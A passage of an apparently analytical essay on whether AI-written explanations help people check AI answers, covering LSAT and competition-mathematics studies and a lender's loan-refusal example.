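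The LSAT results are harder to explain. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students in 2026, but the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues used brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence. Fok classed those expert explanations as ones that don't allow verification, and maybe ChatGPT-5's gave students more to check. But if researchers judge how checkable an explanation is only after seeing whether it helped, no result could count against the theory. They should measure checkability beforehand, for example by asking a separate group to use each explanation to find evidence for or against an answer, and recording how long it takes and how often they succeed.

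Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for something close to this. They first record whether a reader can judge an answer correctly without the model's justification. They then sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly. The score is the average of readers' accuracy in the four groups after seeing the justification. Each group counts equally, so a reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90 percent of the time.

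In a small trial, justifications didn't help 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. The researchers then used language models as readers to test many more justifications. Those written by more accurate models were no better at helping readers catch errors, and were often worse. Changing the justifications' style or adding statements of confidence didn't help either. New information did help, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at a mathematics problem or the result of an outside fact check.

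Fok considers an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to these decisions, and a route drawn through a maze is useful no matter how the AI found it. But none of these experiments on accepting answers tested decisions that depend on a fact about the model, so better results in them wouldn't justify using the same explanation in a refusal letter.

For the debt figure, the lender could replace the model's paragraph of reasons with the car loan entry from the credit report, shown beside the repayment letter, and a warning that the letter gives no account number. An officer could check these quickly. The lender should still test whether officers decide better with this display than with the figure alone, using files that include repayment letters for a different loan.
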